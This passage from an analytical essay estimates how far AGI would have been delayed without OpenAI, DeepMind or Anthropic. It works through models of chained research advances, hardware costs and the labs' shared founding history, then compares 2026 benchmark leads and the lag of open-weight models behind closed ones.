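| 2 | B | A, 12 months | D, 18 months |
| 3 | A | B, 6 months | D, 30 months |
| 4 | A | C, 9 months | D, 36 months |
| 5 | C | A, 3 months | D, 24 months |

Without A, the fifth advance comes 17 months late (2 + 6 + 9). Without B it comes 12 months late, and without C only 3. Those three delays add up to 32 months. But if A, B and C are all missing, D has to make every advance, and the delay is 114 months (6 + 18 + 30 + 36 + 24), or nine and a half years.

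Each laboratory looks dispensable because the other two could replace it. Evidence that no single laboratory mattered much therefore doesn't rule out a very large effect from all three together.

The delays in this example add up because every group waits for the previous result. They would overlap if a rival were working through the whole sequence by itself. If B had its own programme and would have finished the fifth advance ten months after C, removing A could delay that advance by at most ten months. Groups can also shorten the delay by preparing for the next advance while they wait. Without A, the third advance comes six months late. If C could guess what the fourth would be and spent those six months preparing for it, the total delay would fall from 17 months to 11.

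The estimates from the case histories give a rough range for OpenAI. The most likely delays were two years for GPT-3 and nine months for reasoning models, or 33 months in total if they didn't overlap. They probably would have overlapped to some extent, because a company that trained its first very large model in 2022 would have had better chips than OpenAI had in 2020, and might have needed less time to go from that model to a reasoning model.

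### When cheaper hardware absorbs the delay

An advance needs both a method and enough computing power to use it. If R is the date when researchers have the method and H is the date when somebody can afford the hardware, the advance comes at the later of the two:

date = max(R, H)

In the example, R for the fifth advance is month 60. Suppose nobody can afford the hardware until month 72, so the method is ready a year before anyone can use it. Without laboratory A, R moves to month 77, and the fifth advance comes five months late instead of 17. Without all three laboratories, R moves to month 174, and the delay is 102 months instead of 114. A wait for hardware can therefore offset most of a short delay but only a small part of a long one.

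One participant in online discussions of OpenAI's influence described two extremes. If the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives, OpenAI only made GPT-3 and GPT-4 available earlier, which left more time to study such systems. If the date depends on a series of insights and bold experiments, every step that OpenAI sped up also made AGI arrive sooner. The participant thought reality was closer to the second. Others put more weight on hardware, since video games and other industries would have paid for better chips anyway.

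The figures on training compute favour an intermediate view. Gundlach and colleagues put its growth in notable models at about 4.1-fold a year, while Peter Barnett put the growth in what a dollar buys at only 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing therefore accounts for

ln 1.3 / ln 4.1 = 19 per cent

of the growth. Most of the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs. After ten years of falling prices, a fixed budget would buy about 14 times as much computing, which the laboratories' actual growth supplied in under two years. A latecomer could still catch up quickly by spending far more, but somebody would first have to decide to.

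The laboratories also affected prices. Their orders gave Nvidia a reason to design chips for training large networks and manufacturers a reason to build more capacity. Without those orders, H would probably have moved later too.

### Laboratories that share a history

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not arise independently, though they are often treated as backups for one another. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when most researchers avoided the term. Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

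Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. The founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, influenced the origins of at least two of the three laboratories. He helped introduce people who wanted to build such AI to people with money. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

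Removing one laboratory could also have prevented others from being founded. Without DeepMind, OpenAI's founders would have had a less alarming rival, and might not have acted in 2015. Without OpenAI, Amodei and his colleagues could not have left it to found Anthropic. But the researchers at a removed laboratory could have done similar work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and without OpenAI he would probably have gone on training large networks at Google.

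Shared causes make it more likely that all the backups fail together. Suppose that a leading laboratory is missing, and that each of three others has a 50 per cent chance of taking its place within two years. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them does is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Now suppose that everything depends on whether investors and researchers have come to believe in AGI, which is as likely as not. If they have, each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance, and if they haven't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Every laboratory's overall chance is still 50 per cent, but the probability that none steps in is

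0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5 per cent

nearly three times as high.

The belief that AGI is coming may be such a common cause. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to be first. They trace this reasoning to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asserted in 1983 that machines would inevitably surpass humans and ten years later added competition as one of the reasons. Altman reasoned the same way in his message to Musk. When several founders reason like this, each can be right that the others would have gone ahead anyway, but the race as a whole still depends on their shared belief.

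But that belief had many sources, which supports the determinists' case. The historian Henry Adams calculated in the 1900s that the curve of technological progress would be nearly vertical by 2025, and the mathematician John von Neumann is said to have talked of an approaching "singularity" by the 1950s. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts reached a wide audience. If Yudkowsky had chosen another career, a young researcher who wanted to build thinking machines would still have found plenty of encouragement, though perhaps less funding.

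### Imagined worlds without these laboratories

One writer has worked out a detailed alternative history in which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist and nobody prominent warns about AGI. AlexNet still wins its contest, but the investment that followed in reality comes years later. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the research. Transformers still come out of work on translation, but no one proposes making them as large as possible. In 2021, cloud companies offer models a little better than GPT-2 as another office tool.

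The companies notice the benefits of scale only around 2025, about three years late, when their largest models reach the training compute of GPT-3.5. Progress then speeds up, because chips have become cheaper and the companies already earn money from their models. A model on the scale of GPT-4 costs millions of dollars in 2026 instead of a hundred million or more. By 2028 AI in this scenario is nearly as advanced as an aggressive forecast predicts for our own world, but people have done little work on safety because they spent those years treating AI as ordinary software.

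The writer says this is a story, not evidence, but it shows what a late start followed by rapid catching up would require. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several firms during the pandemic, so chip production can grow quickly once demand arrives. Without that convenient licensing, the late starters would have to wait for new factories. They would also have to raise spending from millions to billions of dollars within about two years.

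Other people have made numerical estimates for similar questions, mostly in online discussions among people who worry about AI risk. They imagined removing different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| What is missing | Estimated effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and anyone like them | Progress 6 months to a year behind by 2025 | Thinking machines were already a familiar idea, and many people were pursuing similar opportunities |
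| OpenAI's bets on scale and on training from human feedback | Something like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years later | Few organisations could have made these bets, and fewer would have |
| The influence of Yudkowsky's circle | AGI about 5 years later on average | None given for the figure, though another participant thought cheap hardware would tempt somebody within a decade |
| A ten-year head start in research aimed at AGI | AGI less than 4 years later | Late starters would have one or two more generations of hardware |
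| All three laboratories, closed early in the language-model boom | Possibly a few decades | Only their leaders had a serious plan to reach AGI |

The lowest estimate of the delay relies on the ambition to build AGI having been widespread. In 2010 a student could come across the Turing test in a philosophy course, robot rebellions in films and forecasts of human-level computers in bookshops. But GPT-3 also needed somebody to approve an unusually large payment, and the familiarity of the idea didn't guarantee that anyone would. The alternative history makes a similar objection, that Microsoft and Facebook would have had little reason to concentrate on language models if they had led the field.

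The person who estimated a delay of three to seven years described the figure as eyeballing. The lower end is easier to defend. A delay of about two years to GPT-3 would account for much of the three years, and companies would then have needed time to turn a raw model into a usable assistant. A seven-year delay would require nearly everyone to ignore the results of steadily growing models until almost 2030, while computing became cheaper and Nvidia had a strong incentive to advertise what its chips could do.

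The fourth row shows how a late start can delay AGI by much less than the start itself was delayed. If AGI actually takes 15 years of work, but researchers who start ten years later need only nine because they have better hardware, AGI arrives 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 years later. This speedup is plausible if researchers mostly try many designs until one works on the available chips. It is much less plausible if the work consists of long experiments that each need the result of the last.

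Later events have weakened the argument for a delay of decades, which assumed that without the three laboratories, other companies would enlarge language models but not find their way to AGI for a long time. That assumption was reasonable while few other organisations were trying. By late 2026, several more had built models close to the best, although they did so after watching the leaders succeed.

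All these estimates share a bias that is hard to correct. Most participants belong to the community whose influence they were assessing, and people tend to overrate the importance of groups they know well, whether they are proud of that influence or regret it.

### How close the developers are in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the lead on that score has passed between companies several times. OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025 with 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November, OpenAI regained the lead in December, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it 47 days later with 162.5, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

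The order also depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the companies' next models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent when graded by hand, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

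Companies that release their models' weights are a little further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score to the day that open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
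| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The length of the lag depends on which date is used. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. But Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), which makes the lag 52 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. He notes that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

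The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability.

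### Why these gaps don't measure the delay

A follower that is three months behind would not necessarily reach AGI three months later if the leader disappeared. If a leader takes 12 months to make each advance and a follower takes three months to copy it, the leader finishes five advances in month 60 and the follower in month 63. Without the leader, a follower that needs 18 months per advance would finish in month 90, a delay of 30 months, while one that needs 13 would finish in month 65, a delay of five months. The observed lag is three months in both cases because it depends only on how fast the follower copies.

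The delay could also be shorter than the lag. A company that knows a rival will soon publish a method may wait for it instead of paying to develop it. The leader and the follower also compete for chips and researchers, and some of these would become available if the leader closed. A follower with strong researchers of its own might therefore speed up without the leader, at least for a while.

People disagree about how much today's followers depend on the leaders. Some critics think Chinese companies catch up mainly by distilling the leaders' models. Anthropic tightened its defences against this in 2026, and Chinese companies then went about two months without releasing a major flagship model, which many people took as confirmation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disagrees. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in its own design, including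 a new form of attention, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro was even better despite the stronger defences.

That is good evidence that Moonshot can do more than copy outputs, but not that it could have kept the same pace alone. Even a laboratory that never trains on a rival's answers learns what is possible from the rival's releases. The leading laboratories also learn from each other this way. OpenAI and Anthropic exchange first place every few months, and each can see what the other has achieved, so we can't tell from their close scores how fast either would have moved without that information.

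### Removing one laboratory, or all three

If nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, AGI would probably arrive one to three years later, most likely about two. This estimate combines the delays to GPT-3 and reasoning models, then subtracts some time because those delays partly overlap and because cheaper hardware would have allowed some catching up. It assumes that most of OpenAI's researchers would have done similar work elsewhere. If Google had hired them and still declined to train very large models, the delay could be longer.

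Anthropic's absence would probably have mattered less. None of the nine advances in the case histories came from Anthropic, and its founders had the skills and desire to train large models wherever they worked. They might have stayed at OpenAI. A delay of a few months seems a reasonable estimate, though Anthropic's growing share of the best models since 2025 makes this less certain.

DeepMind is the hardest laboratory to assess. Its own advances in these histories, such as the second paper on the variational autoencoder and the Chinchilla correction, had substitutes or saved less than a year. If OpenAI's founders would have started it without DeepMind, removing DeepMind might have delayed AGI by a year or less. But if they started OpenAI because they feared Google and DeepMind, then without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have existed either.

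Without any of the three laboratories, a delay of three to eight years seems plausible. A three-year delay would require a large technology company to notice the benefits of scale by about 2023 and quickly increase its spending. The delay could reach eight years if companies spent several years on profitable but unambitious language models and the chip industry had received fewer large orders. A delay of a few decades would require companies to overlook the value of larger models for much longer than is likely given rising commercial interest.

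Closing a laboratory now would be different from never having founded it, because its papers would remain, its staff could join competitors, and the competitors already know which methods worked. If one of the three closed in December 2026, the other two would probably reach AGI within months of when they otherwise would have. If all three closed together, the companies now a few months behind would have to find each new method themselves, and nobody has yet been able to observe how quickly they do that.
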